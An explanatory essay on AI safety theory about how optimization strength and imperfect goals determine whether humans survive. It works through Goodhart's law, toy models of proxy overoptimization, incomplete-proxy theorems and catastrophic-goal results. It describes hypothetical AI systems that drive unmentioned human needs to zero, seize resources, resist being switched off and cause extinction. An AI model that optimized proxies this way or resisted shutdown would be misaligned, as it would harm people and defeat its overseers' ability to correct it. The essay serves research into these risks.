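# Optimization strength and the range of AI goals that humans could survive

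## What it means for a goal to leave humans alive

In AI safety research, a goal is a ranking of the ways the world could turn out, and an agent acts to bring about outcomes it ranks highly. The worlds at the top of the ranking may or may not contain living humans. An agent can prefer a world without humans even if it isn't hostile to them, because humans occupy land and use energy that could serve some other purpose. Whether humans survive depends on both an AI's goal and how strongly the AI pursues it. A weak agent that slightly prefers a world without people may change almost nothing, while a strong agent with the same slight preference may bring that world about.

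Researchers usually write the ranking as a function that assigns a number to every possible state of the world. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call these value functions and use one for the humans and another for the AI. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses the older term from decision theory, utility functions. The numbers give both the order of outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. They have no absolute scale, so doubling every value or adding ten to each leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Philosophers dispute whether real AI systems behave like maximizers of any such function, a debate that Neth notes and then sets aside. The formal results below assume that they do.

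The survivable region is the set of goals that would leave humans alive if an AI pursued them at a given strength with given resources. Its size matters because further training, or changes the AI makes to itself, could shift the AI's goal. Goal drift is any such shift that nobody intended. If the region is wide, a goal that starts inside it can drift considerably and still be inside. If it is narrow, developers have to get the goal almost exactly right and then keep it from drifting. The region also changes with the AI's resources, so a goal that is safe when the AI is weak may fall outside the region once the AI has more resources. This suggests the hypothesis that survival depends more on an AI's power, and on how much its goal still gains from extra resources once it has plenty, than on the direction in which the goal has drifted.

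### Survival and a good future

Leaving humans alive is a minimal standard, since billions of people could be alive in a future that is dreadful by human standards. A future without any humans could also conceivably be splendid. Much of the literature is about how good a future would be, with little on whether humans would survive.

The best-known example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that any future not shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He argued this by imagining minds that each lack part of what humans value. A mind with nearly all human values except boredom may spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. A mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love, but does not care whether anything lies behind them,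 may settle for the feelings alone. A mind with no regard for subjective experience might make genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claimed that there is more than one value whose omission alone would make the future nearly worthless, but he did not claim this of every value.

These cases don't settle whether humans are dead. People could be alive somewhere in a future given over to one endlessly repeated experience, and that future would be just as empty by Yudkowsky's standard. A future could also meet his standard without humans, since he counts a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits as what the future looks like "if things go right". Nobody is left in the universe tiled with paperclips that he also describes, but those deaths follow from the further premises that the machine always pursues more paperclips and can reach all the matter there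 is.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a related point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. This happens because of competition for resources. An unmentioned feature, meaning an aspect of the world that matters to humans but is not in the agent's goal, has no value to the agent for its own sake. If keeping rivers clean costs money that could raise the objective even slightly, an optimal system spends the money elsewhere. If a feature competes with nothing, the objective gives no reason to change it, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often".

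*Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, from AI Impacts, records two premises that Russell gave before this remark. The first was that an AI's utility function may not match human values, and the second was that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and to acquire physical and computational resources for its task. The second premise bears more directly on survival, because humans also need physical resources. But the conclusion that humans die also requires that the goal doesn't protect human life, that keeping people alive takes up something the AI could use, and that the AI is able to reduce the human population to zero. In the sentence after the remark, which the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted, Russell warned of "an irreversible impact on humanity", a phrase that covers extinction and many other outcomes.

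The same caution applies to recent formal work. Cross and colleagues call an AI's goal catastrophic if ever-stronger optimization drives the expected value of the world, as humans judge it, down to the value of the worst available world. If that world is a crowded prison, a catastrophic goal in this sense leaves everybody alive.

### How a proxy fails under pressure

The goal an AI pursues is normally a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what humans want. Proxies tend to work until someone optimizes for them. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four kinds.

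- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the true aim plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. The winner is still better than average in expectation, only less good than its score.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and aim, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
- **Adversarial:** another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. In a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.
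- **Extremal:** a proxy that tracks the true aim in ordinary conditions stops tracking it at extreme values.

Extremal Goodhart is most directly relevant to survival, because a powerful AI could produce worlds unlike any that people have seen. A world where the proxy takes an extreme value may differ greatly from those where people observed that the proxy and the aim were correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

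In the first, model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that happens to be accurate in the observed range. Suppose the true worth of some quantity x is x − 0.01x², and people have only seen values of x up to 5. Across that range, x is a good proxy because the squared term is too small to notice, and the true worth is never more than 5% below x. An agent that maximizes x will improve matters until x reaches 50. Increasing x further is overoptimization, the pursuit of a proxy beyond the point where the true aim starts to fall. The true worth drops to zero at x = 100 and to −200 at x = 200.

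The second way is a change in regime, where the relationship is different beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, so the usual link between measured speed and damage fails in the worst storms. They also note that the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so someone could learn the rule for that layer perfectly and still be wrong higher up. A better fit to existing data can sometimes fix model insufficiency, but a change in regime may not show up in the data until the system has crossed the boundary.

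### Measuring optimization strength

Optimization strength is how far an agent moves the world from what would have happened anyway towards what its goal ranks highest. Measuring it requires a base distribution p over outcomes before any optimization. Researchers measure the movement away from p in several ways, which sometimes give different results.

One approach uses a weight k on the goal. Write g(x) for the value that the agent's goal gives to world x. In the main example of Cross and colleagues, the Boltzmann optimizer, the probability of each world after optimization is proportional to

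p(x) e^(k g(x)).

At k = 0, the base distribution is unchanged. Each unit increase in k multiplies the odds of a higher-ranked world against a lower-ranked one by e raised to the difference in their goal values, and as k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the highest-ranked worlds. The parameter λ in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar role, with lower values corresponding to tighter constraints on the agent. The exponential weight is smooth and easy to calculate with, but the size of k is meaningful only relative to the units of g, because doubling every goal value has the same effect as doubling k.

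Another approach measures optimization by how small a target the agent hits. An agent that picks at random from the best fraction q of the base distribution exerts log2(1/q) bits of optimization. Picking from the best quarter is 2 bits, and from the best millionth about 20. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, which scores an outcome by the share of all possible outcomes that rank as high or higher. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise treats strong optimization pressure as the limit in which the selected top fraction shrinks to zero. Because this measure uses only the order of outcomes, rescaling the goal does not affect it. It also doesn't measure effort, so a lucky draw can score as high as a careful plan. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and he offered it as an ideal standard.

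The last measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, comes from information theory. If P is the distribution after optimization, its KL divergence from p is the sum over all worlds of P(x) log2(P(x)/p(x)). It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as P puts weight on worlds that were improbable under p. The formula does not include the goal, so KL divergence measures how far the world has moved but not whether it moved towards anything. An agent that scrambled the world to no purpose could score highly. KL divergence is still closely related to the other measures. Picking from the best fraction q gives a divergence of exactly log2(1/q) bits, provided that all the outcomes are distinguishable. Of all the distributions that reach a given average goal value, the one with the form p(x)e^(k g(x)) has the smallest KL divergence from p.

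### An illustration with two worlds

An invented example shows how increasing optimization strength alone can remove humans. Suppose only two worlds are possible. World A contains humans, has a base probability of 0.999999, and scores 0.9 on the AI's goal. World B contains no humans, has a base probability of 0.000001, and scores 1.0. Under the weighted form, the odds of B against A are about 0.000001 × e^(0.1k).

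| Weight k | Chance of world B | Bits of selection giving the same chance | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.015% | 7.2 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 2.2% | 14.4 | 0.3 |
| 138 | about 50% | 18.9 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 19.9 | 19.9 |

The goal is the same in every row. An observer who watched this AI at k = 50 would see it coexist with humans in all but about one case in 7,000, and could easily conclude that its goal was harmless. This is also a small example of extremal Goodhart. Under the base distribution, a high goal value almost always goes with living humans, but the highest value never does. The two right-hand columns differ in the middle rows because selection uses most of its bits to discard copies of world A, which are all alike in a two-world model, so the distribution hardly changes.

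The two worlds become equally likely at the even point, where k equals the natural logarithm of the prior odds of A against B, divided by the gap in goal value. Here that is 13.8 divided by 0.1, or about 138. World B's rarity gives humans little protection, because if it had started out a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, the even point would have risen only to about 276. Shrinking the gap helps more, and a gap of 0.01 would have put the even point near 1,380.

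The rule also determines which goals are survivable. Suppose a goal assigns each of the two worlds a value between 0 and 1, and counts as survivable if world A remains more likely than world B. When k is below about 13.8, every goal is survivable, even one that values A, the human world, at 0 and B, the empty world, at 1. At k = 138, a goal is survivable only if it values B less than 0.1 above A. As k grows without bound, only goals that value A at least as highly as B remain survivable. If both values are drawn uniformly at random, the survivable share falls from 100% to about 60% at k = 138, then approaches 50%. In this model, the direction of the goal doesn't affect survivability at low strength but fully determines it at very high strength, which already counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. The 50% floor is generous because half of the worlds in the model contain humans.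 If only one world in a hundred did, a random ranking would put it first 1% of the time. Nobody knows whether drifted goals would resemble random draws.

The parameter k also doesn't capture everything that people mean by power. A world with a base probability of zero stays at zero however large the weight, and Cross and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that every world starts with some chance. That assumption may be false for an actual AI. If the AI lacks the means to bring about a world without humans, it leaves them alive no matter how highly its goal ranks that world. More resources could change this without changing the goal or k.

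## A goal that leaves something out

In the two-world example, the AI's goal happened to rank the world without humans slightly higher. A common explanation for such a ranking is that the people who wrote the goal left out something humans need. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this mathematically and asked when an incomplete goal does harm. They begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved because his food turned to gold too.

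### Features, costs and a partial goal

The model describes the world by a list of numbers, one for each feature that humans care about. The humans' utility function U rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. Each feature has a lower bound, the lowest value it can take. A cost function C also rises with every feature, and a state of the world is feasible only if C is zero or less. C is like total spending minus the available budget, so nobody can raise all the features indefinitely.

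The humans in the model can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. They give the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the features, because listing everything they care about is impractical. Neth calls this a subset proxy. (Cross and colleagues have since studied proxies that include every feature.) The robot then moves the world step by step through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about its route except that the proxy eventually gets as high as any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

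In this model, stronger optimization means that the robot gets further along its route before stopping. There is no weight k and no base distribution. The theorems describe only where the route ends. As Neth points out, they don't show how fast the world gets there, which would require further assumptions about how the robot moves.

### Why unmentioned features hit their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is by contradiction:

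1. Suppose that some unmentioned feature, k, is above its lower bound in the final state.
2. Reduce k slightly. The new state is still feasible, and it costs less, because cost rises with every feature.
3. The proxy has the same value as before, because it does not depend on k.
4. Spend the savings on a feature that the proxy does include. Cost is continuous, so the savings will pay for at least a small increase.
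5. The proxy is now higher than it was in the supposed final state. But the robot only settles where the proxy is as high as possible, so that state cannot have been final.

The proof holds however small the gain in the proxy is. A robot that optimizes the proxy fully will use up a feature the proxy leaves out, even for an improvement too small to notice.

These steps don't involve human utility, so the proof cannot show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal". For survival, though, this is the most useful result in the paper. Suppose that humans need a minimum amount of feature k to live, where k could be food or habitable land. If the goal doesn't mention k, and the lower bound on k is below that minimum, then nobody is alive in the final state. This holds regardless of how humans value anything, but it relies on the lower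 bound and on the assumption that cutting k always frees something the robot can use.

### An example with two features

Neth gives an example that can be worked out by hand. The world has two features, x and y, neither of which can be negative. The budget limits 2^x + 2^y to at most 20, so each additional unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. The highest feasible true utility is about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32.

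Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3. The budget isn't fully used, so the robot can at first raise x without changing y. Once the budget is used up, it has to lower y to raise x further.

| Stage | y | x | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget spent on x | 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| y cut to 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| y cut to 1 | 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| y cut to 0 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

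True utility rises a little and then falls well below its starting value. If the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2 instead, the robot ends in the same corner, but true utility rises overall, from 4 to about 4.25, so by that measure the humans are better off for having switched the robot on.

Neth suggests happiness and beauty as the two features. If y is instead what humans need to live, and they die when it falls below 1, then everybody dies in both runs, because both end with y at zero. This includes the run in which total utility rose. Because utility is the sum x + y, enough x can make up for having nothing to live on. Few people would accept that trade, and a more realistic utility function would drop steeply as y fell toward 1.

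The table also shows that the humans die only when x is close to its maximum. When y reaches 1, x is already at 4.17, which is 98% of its maximum, so a robot that aimed only for 98% would leave the humans alive. The weight k from the two-world example shows the same pattern. Suppose that each row with a lower y starts out a million times less likely than the row above it. The even point is then about k = 33 for cutting y from 3 to 2, about 81 for cutting it from 2 to 1, and about 177 for the last cut, which kills everyone.

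This margin comes from the shape of the budget. If the limit were that x + y be at most 5, every unit taken from the humans would give the robot a full unit of x. Leaving them the 1 they need would reduce x by a fifth of its maximum, and the even point for the last cut would be about 14. The goal omits the same thing in both versions, which differ only in how much the robot gains from the last resources it takes.

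### The compactness theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns how bad the outcome is by the humans' own standards. Its condition applies to the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least some utility u to the humans, ignoring the lower bounds. For every u, this set must be compact, which here means that it contains its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, any change to the world, if pushed far enough, either exceeds the cost limit or becomes undesirable.

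Diminishing returns help to ensure compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the extra utility from slightly more of it, divided by the extra cost. When utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each feature, and the extra cost of increasing a feature never gets close to zero, compactness holds if every feature's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the feature grows.

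The theorem is that compactness holds if and only if the following is true for every utility level u, however low, every subset proxy that rises with all its features, and every feature k that the proxy leaves out. There is some threshold such that, if the lower bound on k is below it, optimizing the proxy eventually brings human utility down to u or less. Compactness leads to this because it guarantees that, among the states that the available resources allow and that give humans utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. If k can fall far enough, the robot can exceed that value by cutting k and using the freed resources to raise features that the proxy includes. The states with the highest proxy value must therefore give humans utility below u.

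Neth's first objection is that the theorem does not establish how low the bounds are. His example satisfies compactness, but the run from (2,2) ends with the humans better off because y cannot go below zero. If y could fall to −1, the same run would end at about 3.29, lower than its starting value of 4. If y could fall to −10, it would end at about −5.7. The damage is unlimited only if some unmentioned feature can fall without limit.

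This objection matters less for survival. The number of living humans can't fall below zero, so a theorem about unlimited losses doesn't describe extinction very well, but extinction only requires the number to reach zero. Survival depends on whether a feature's lower bound is below what people need. A small, bounded drop in one feature could be fatal, while another feature could fall without limit and make life miserable without killing anyone.

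Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. If u is set to that value, every affordable state is worth at least u. Since it is always affordable to have less of something, the set of affordable states worth at least u is unbounded and so not compact. Neth illustrates this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that maps all utilities to between 0 and 1. The order of the states is unchanged, and the robot ends in the same corner as before, but the theorem no longer applies. Anyone who thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome, and gives it a finite value, has a utility function of this kind.

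Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. When this holds, fully optimizing the proxy always misses the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today's. When this holds, fully optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are today.

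In the two-feature example, Minimal Balance holds for both runs, because the best state has y at 3.32. Actual Balance holds for the run from (3,3), because no state with y at zero has a utility above 4.25. It fails for the run from (2,2), which starts with a utility of only 4. Unlike compactness, Actual Balance distinguishes the run that did harm from the one that did not. It also requires much weaker assumptions about the utility function, because it depends only on the order of the states and still applies when utility has a worst value.

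Neth supports Actual Balance by suggesting that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. This is debatable for many features but hard to deny for whatever keeps people alive. In that case, the condition is that no feasible world lacking the means of human life is better than the present one.

### The simulation and the proposed remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. Its four features are ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is their sum. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Diversity and well-being are high at the start. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation,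 utility climbed, leveled off and then dropped quickly. They repeated the simulation with each of the other pairs of features as the proxy, and utility always ended below its starting value.

A rough calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose the two features in the proxy start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the system trades them off evenly, it passes through a state where all four are 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. It ends with the proxy features at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is real but modest. It is also limited, because −5 and 5 have the same square, so the system has no reason to push diversity below zero.

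The first of the paper's two remedies is a robot that keeps every unmentioned feature at its starting value. If the proxy also weighs the features it does mention as the humans do, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. Humans who had enough to live on at the start would still have it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, added in the published reviews (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020) that the world changes on its own. If a tree is growing and the goal doesn't mention its height, the robot has to keep cutting it back. Similarly, a robot that had to hold the human population constant would have to bring it back down whenever births exceeded deaths.

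The other remedy is regular interaction, in which humans look at the world at fixed intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of some unmentioned feature between two checks for a negligible gain, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces unmentioned features only when doing so increases something in the proxy. If the humans then choose the features with the highest sensitivities as the proxy, sufficiently small steps are certain to improve true utility, and the humans can change the proxy as they go. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for humans to react. If both remedies are used together, with a proxy made up of the most and least sensitive features and everything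 else held constant, the process converges on the best feasible state.

Both the NeurIPS reviewer and Neth object that nobody can calculate the sensitivities without knowing the true utility function, and anyone who knew it could give it to the robot instead of a proxy. Sensitivity is also a poor guide to what people need to survive, because it measures the value of having slightly more of something. Necessities often score low while they are plentiful, since few people would give up much for slightly more breathable air. The method would therefore tend to leave necessities out of the proxy until they became scarce.

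Neth prefers the more modest procedure of running the proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. In the two-feature example it would save the humans, because on the route in the table true utility starts to fall as soon as y does, when y is still 3. Neth notes that the procedure could fail elsewhere if the harm appears only after a delay, if something other than the AI is causing it, or if the AI doesn't let anyone switch it off.

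### When the lower bound on survival is zero

The lower bounds are fixed numbers in the model, but in practice the lower bound on what humans need represents whatever the AI can't take from them. Physics allows the number of living humans to fall to zero, so a bound above zero has to come from some obstacle, such as enforced laws, weapons, rival AIs or the distance between human settlements.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out an argument that such obstacles fail in the limit, because any restriction on an agent is itself part of the agent's environment and the real world offers many ways around restrictions. The argument leads to a hypothesis called the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which holds that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. This version is weak because it concerns only the limit. The paper does not attempt a quantitative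 version, which would have to estimate how much optimization is enough to cause extinction and how that amount depends on the goal.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an argument for extinction has to show more than that an AI could cause severe harm. It also has to show why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. An AI could be strong enough to take everything that one city depends on and still be unable to do the same to the whole species.

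These two positions are compatible if the lower bound falls from somewhere above the survival minimum to zero as the AI becomes more powerful. That would support the part of the hypothesis about power.

### When competition for resources is too weak

Even if the lower bound is zero, the AI pushes humans down to it only if taking what they need always frees something the AI can use. The model guarantees this by assuming that increasing any feature always takes more resources. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that these assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader might not notice.

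The assumption fails if humans and the AI draw on separate resources. Suppose x and y in the two-feature example each had their own limit of 4. Cutting y would then not increase x, and the robot would be indifferent between all states with x at 4, whatever the value of y.

The assumption also fails if the goal requires living people. The recommendation system may gain revenue by making its users miserable, up to a point, but it earns nothing from advertisements if nobody is there to watch them. A population of zero would be the worst outcome for this proxy, even though survival isn't part of it. This protects people only as long as the system cannot produce the clicks in some other way.

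Finally, the robot in the model loses nothing by taking from humans. Real humans would resist, and the robot could lose more in the fight than it gained. In the two-feature example, taking the last unit of y raises x by only 0.08, so even a small loss from conflict would outweigh the gain.

Researchers disagree about how often these exceptions would apply to a capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper* (2015) presents Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares's argument that, under very general assumptions, "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources". Sienicki and Sienicki accept the narrower claim that gaining new options without giving anything up never leaves an agent worse off, since it can ignore them. But the agent may do no better, and in practice acquiring resources takes time and can provoke a response. The disagreement is therefore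 partly about how hard resources are to acquire. An AI that can easily overcome resistance will find smaller gains worth taking, so greater power weakens this protection too.

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that "incompleteness alone does not establish an unsafe specification". On their account, a specification has a dangerous defect if at least one of the policies it ranks highest is unacceptable to humans. Even then, permissions or other safeguards may stop the AI from carrying out that policy. If "acceptable" means only that humans stay alive, a goal could omit almost everything people value and still not have this defect, as long as humans survive under every policy it ranks highest. Whether the recommendation system's goal has the defect depends on whether it requires real people to watch the advertisements.

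## A goal that is nearly right

An AI's goal could include everything humans care about and still be slightly wrong. It might weigh two features in the wrong proportion, or rely on a concept of happiness that differs a little from the human one. Yudkowsky expected even errors of this kind to be ruinous. In a remark discussed in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism*, he imagined an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and claimed that the value an AI creates "falls off rapidly" as the description mutates. His claim is about lost value, whereas human survival depends on whether the error is large enough, and the AI pursues the goal strongly enough, to kill everyone.

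### How strong pursuit magnifies a small error

The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for this fragility is an application of extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong goal and the true aim are correlated across ordinary worlds, but a strong optimizer searches a far larger space. If the correlation breaks down there, the world that scores highest on the wrong goal is, in expectation, no better by human standards than a world picked at random.

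If this is right, it threatens human survival as well as value, because almost no random arrangement of matter contains living humans. But a random pick from only the futures that were likely anyway would probably contain humans, since most of those futures do. The argument therefore points to extinction only if the AI can reach arrangements of matter far outside that range. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, and notes that it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

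An AI may have to pursue a slightly wrong goal to an extreme before the results differ much from what humans want, but a mild effort is enough if the goal is very wrong. Even mild efforts to make paperclips and to satisfy human aims have very different results, so making paperclips is a poor example of a goal that is nearly right. A better example is the goal of an assistant whose developers wanted it to be helpful, harmless and honest, but whose concepts of these are slightly distorted. If it gives too much weight to physical injury, it may still answer medical questions as its developers intended. But if it controlled a whole country, it might keep everybody indoors to prevent injuries. Even then, people would survive, though they would lose things they value.

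Two goals can lead to the same ordinary choices but differ on whether people should live or die. For example, total utilitarians want the highest sum of everyone's welfare, while average utilitarians want the highest welfare per person. The two theories rank every option identically if the population is fixed, but they can disagree sharply when an agent can change it. On the simplest version of the average view, a world with one ecstatic person is better than a world with eight billion people who are merely content.

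Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. The theories agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because people shaped all of them to fit the same familiar cases. Strong optimization leads to unfamiliar cases, where the theories disagree widely.

### An example from surgery

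Suppose an AI learns cancer surgery from records of human surgeons working with scalpels. Each record includes a score based on roughly how many cancerous cells remained in the patient. If the AI imitates the best surgeons, it will be fairly safe but not much better than they are. It could get a better score by removing more of the cancer with a laser, but it could also do so by dissolving the patient in acid, which would leave no cancerous cells.

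Neither the laser nor the acid resembles anything in the records, so avoiding unfamiliar methods would rule out both. The acid gets the better score. In the recorded operations, when an operation scored well, the patient lived, and that correlation fails only for a method no surgeon would have tried.

One possible safeguard uses the other outcomes that accompanied good scores. Patients whose operations succeeded tended to live longer, so they paid more tax and were more likely to develop dementia. They also thanked the surgeon more often. They may also have complained more about pain, since patients who learned that the operation had failed had worse things to complain about. Under this safeguard, the AI could raise the score only as far as the whole pattern still held. Acid breaks the pattern immediately, but a laser does not necessarily break it.

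The safeguard has drawbacks. An AI that preserved the pattern exactly would cause some needless pain, prompt its patients for thanks and keep their risk of dementia from falling. Humans could tell it which features to ignore, but it would also have to know when to stop improving the good ones. For example, freedom from pain normally goes with a good life, but permanent sedation would end a patient's pain without giving them a good life. If the AI applies the pattern too strictly, it will go back to using the scalpel. Still, the patient's survival is among the easiest features to record, and protecting it doesn't require a complete account of what makes a life good.

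### Nearly right by what measure?

Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with pointing out that Yudkowsky's examples, such as a mind without boredom, are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. They resemble leaving the nostrils out of a written description of a face. A machine learning system trained on many faces makes different mistakes, and most of the faces it produces look like faces. If AIs learn values in the same way, their errors might usually be mild.

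Typical outputs, however, are a poor test of strong optimization. Researchers can adjust an image, pixel by pixel, to make part of an image-recognition network respond as strongly as possible. Without further constraints, the result tends to be noise that a person can't recognize as anything. The same network may classify ordinary photographs very well, and its errors become obvious only when someone searches for the highest response.

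The question "Is human value fragile?" is also incomplete. Fragility is how much the outcome changes when the goal changes, and that depends on how the AI pursues the goal and whether people can correct it. The same error in a goal could be harmless in an AI that asks permission before doing anything irreversible, but fatal in one that maximizes without supervision. Even if two people agree about which worlds are good, one who expects a single AI to take over suddenly may call value fragile, while one who expects AIs to remain a correctable part of a larger system may disagree. In the second, slower scenario, the outcome depends on whether people can correct the AIs faster than the AIs gain influence.

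We also need a way to measure how close two goals are. A person might consider two descriptions of a good life almost identical while an AI represents them as very different. Cross and colleagues define several exact conditions of similarity between the humans' value function f and the agent's value function g, rather than asking about closeness in general, and ask whether a disastrous g could satisfy each one. In their scenario, researchers train an agent until it is guaranteed to meet the condition, which real training cannot ensure, and then deploy it to optimize the world.

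### Optimizers and catastrophic goals

The theorems cover many kinds of optimization, including the Boltzmann optimizer with its weight e^(k g(x)). Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as any rule that takes a strength k, a goal g and a base distribution p, and returns a new distribution over worlds with these properties:

- At k = 0, the new distribution is p.
- As k increases, the expected value of g never falls.
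- As k grows without limit, the chance that g exceeds any given level below its maximum approaches 1.
- As k grows without limit, the expected value of g approaches its maximum.

The last two properties are equivalent for bounded value functions, the only kind the theorems cover. They can differ when the value function is unbounded, because an agent could then put nearly all the probability on worthless worlds and a shrinking share on ever more valuable ones. Its expected value would keep rising even though it almost always got nothing.

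The definition also allows an optimizer that reaches the best world as soon as k is above zero. The same k can therefore mean very different things for different optimizers, and the theorems describe only what happens as strength grows without limit.

A goal is η-catastrophic if, in this limit, it pushes the expected human value to η or below for every optimizer and every base distribution that gives each world some chance. The value of η can be anything from the value of the worst world up to, but not including, that of the best. If η is the value of the worst world, the goal is called simply "catastrophic". A goal that doesn't meet either definition may still be dangerous, because it could ruin the world under some optimizers but not others.

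### One misjudged world

In the simplest version, there are finitely many worlds, and f and g each assign every world a value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). Training guarantees that f and g disagree on at most a fraction β of the worlds.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The humans want both trains to go straight on. A needless turn wastes time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

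| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings, so it passes any test that allows an error rate of one in four. Yet it ranks the crash highest. To see the effect of strength, suppose that the base probability of a crash is 0.1% and that the other settings are equally likely. The Boltzmann optimizer then gives these results:

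| Weight k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 58 | about 50% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

Expected human value peaks at about k = 17, so at k = 20 the agent is already overoptimizing slightly. The railway is still better by human standards than it was at k = 0, despite a higher risk of a crash, because the agent has mostly stopped sending trains on needless turns. Anyone who compared only those two railways would conclude that more optimization was a good idea, but by k = 50 the agent has made the railway worse than it was at k = 0.

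The general theorem is just as strict. If humans rate no world at 1 and don't value all worlds equally, a catastrophic goal can pass the test whenever β allows even one error. The proof uses a goal g that equals f at every world except the humans' worst, which g rates at 1. That world is the agent's unique favorite, so every optimizer converges on it. To exclude such goals, β must be less than one divided by the number of worlds, and then only a perfect copy of f passes. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so a junction with 20 switches has more than a million.

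The result is milder if humans rate some worlds at 1, which makes those worlds perfect. If g also gives 1 to a perfect world, that world is among the agent's favorites, so some optimizer would go there and g is not catastrophic. A catastrophic g must therefore be wrong about every perfect world. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans use at least three different values, it must also be wrong about at least one other world. If 30% of all worlds were perfect, a goal could be wrong about 30% of all worlds without being catastrophic.

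This gives a result about survival if f assigns 1 to every world with living humans and 0 to every other world. A catastrophic goal, meaning one certain to end in extinction, would have to misjudge every inhabited world and at least one empty one. Bare survival therefore seems robust against certain extinction, since many worlds are inhabited and it is hard to misjudge all of them. It is less robust against possible extinction, because an agent that wrongly gives 1 to a single empty world ranks that world level with all the inhabited ones. The Boltzmann optimizer would seldom choose the empty world if it started out rare, but another optimizer might choose it every time.

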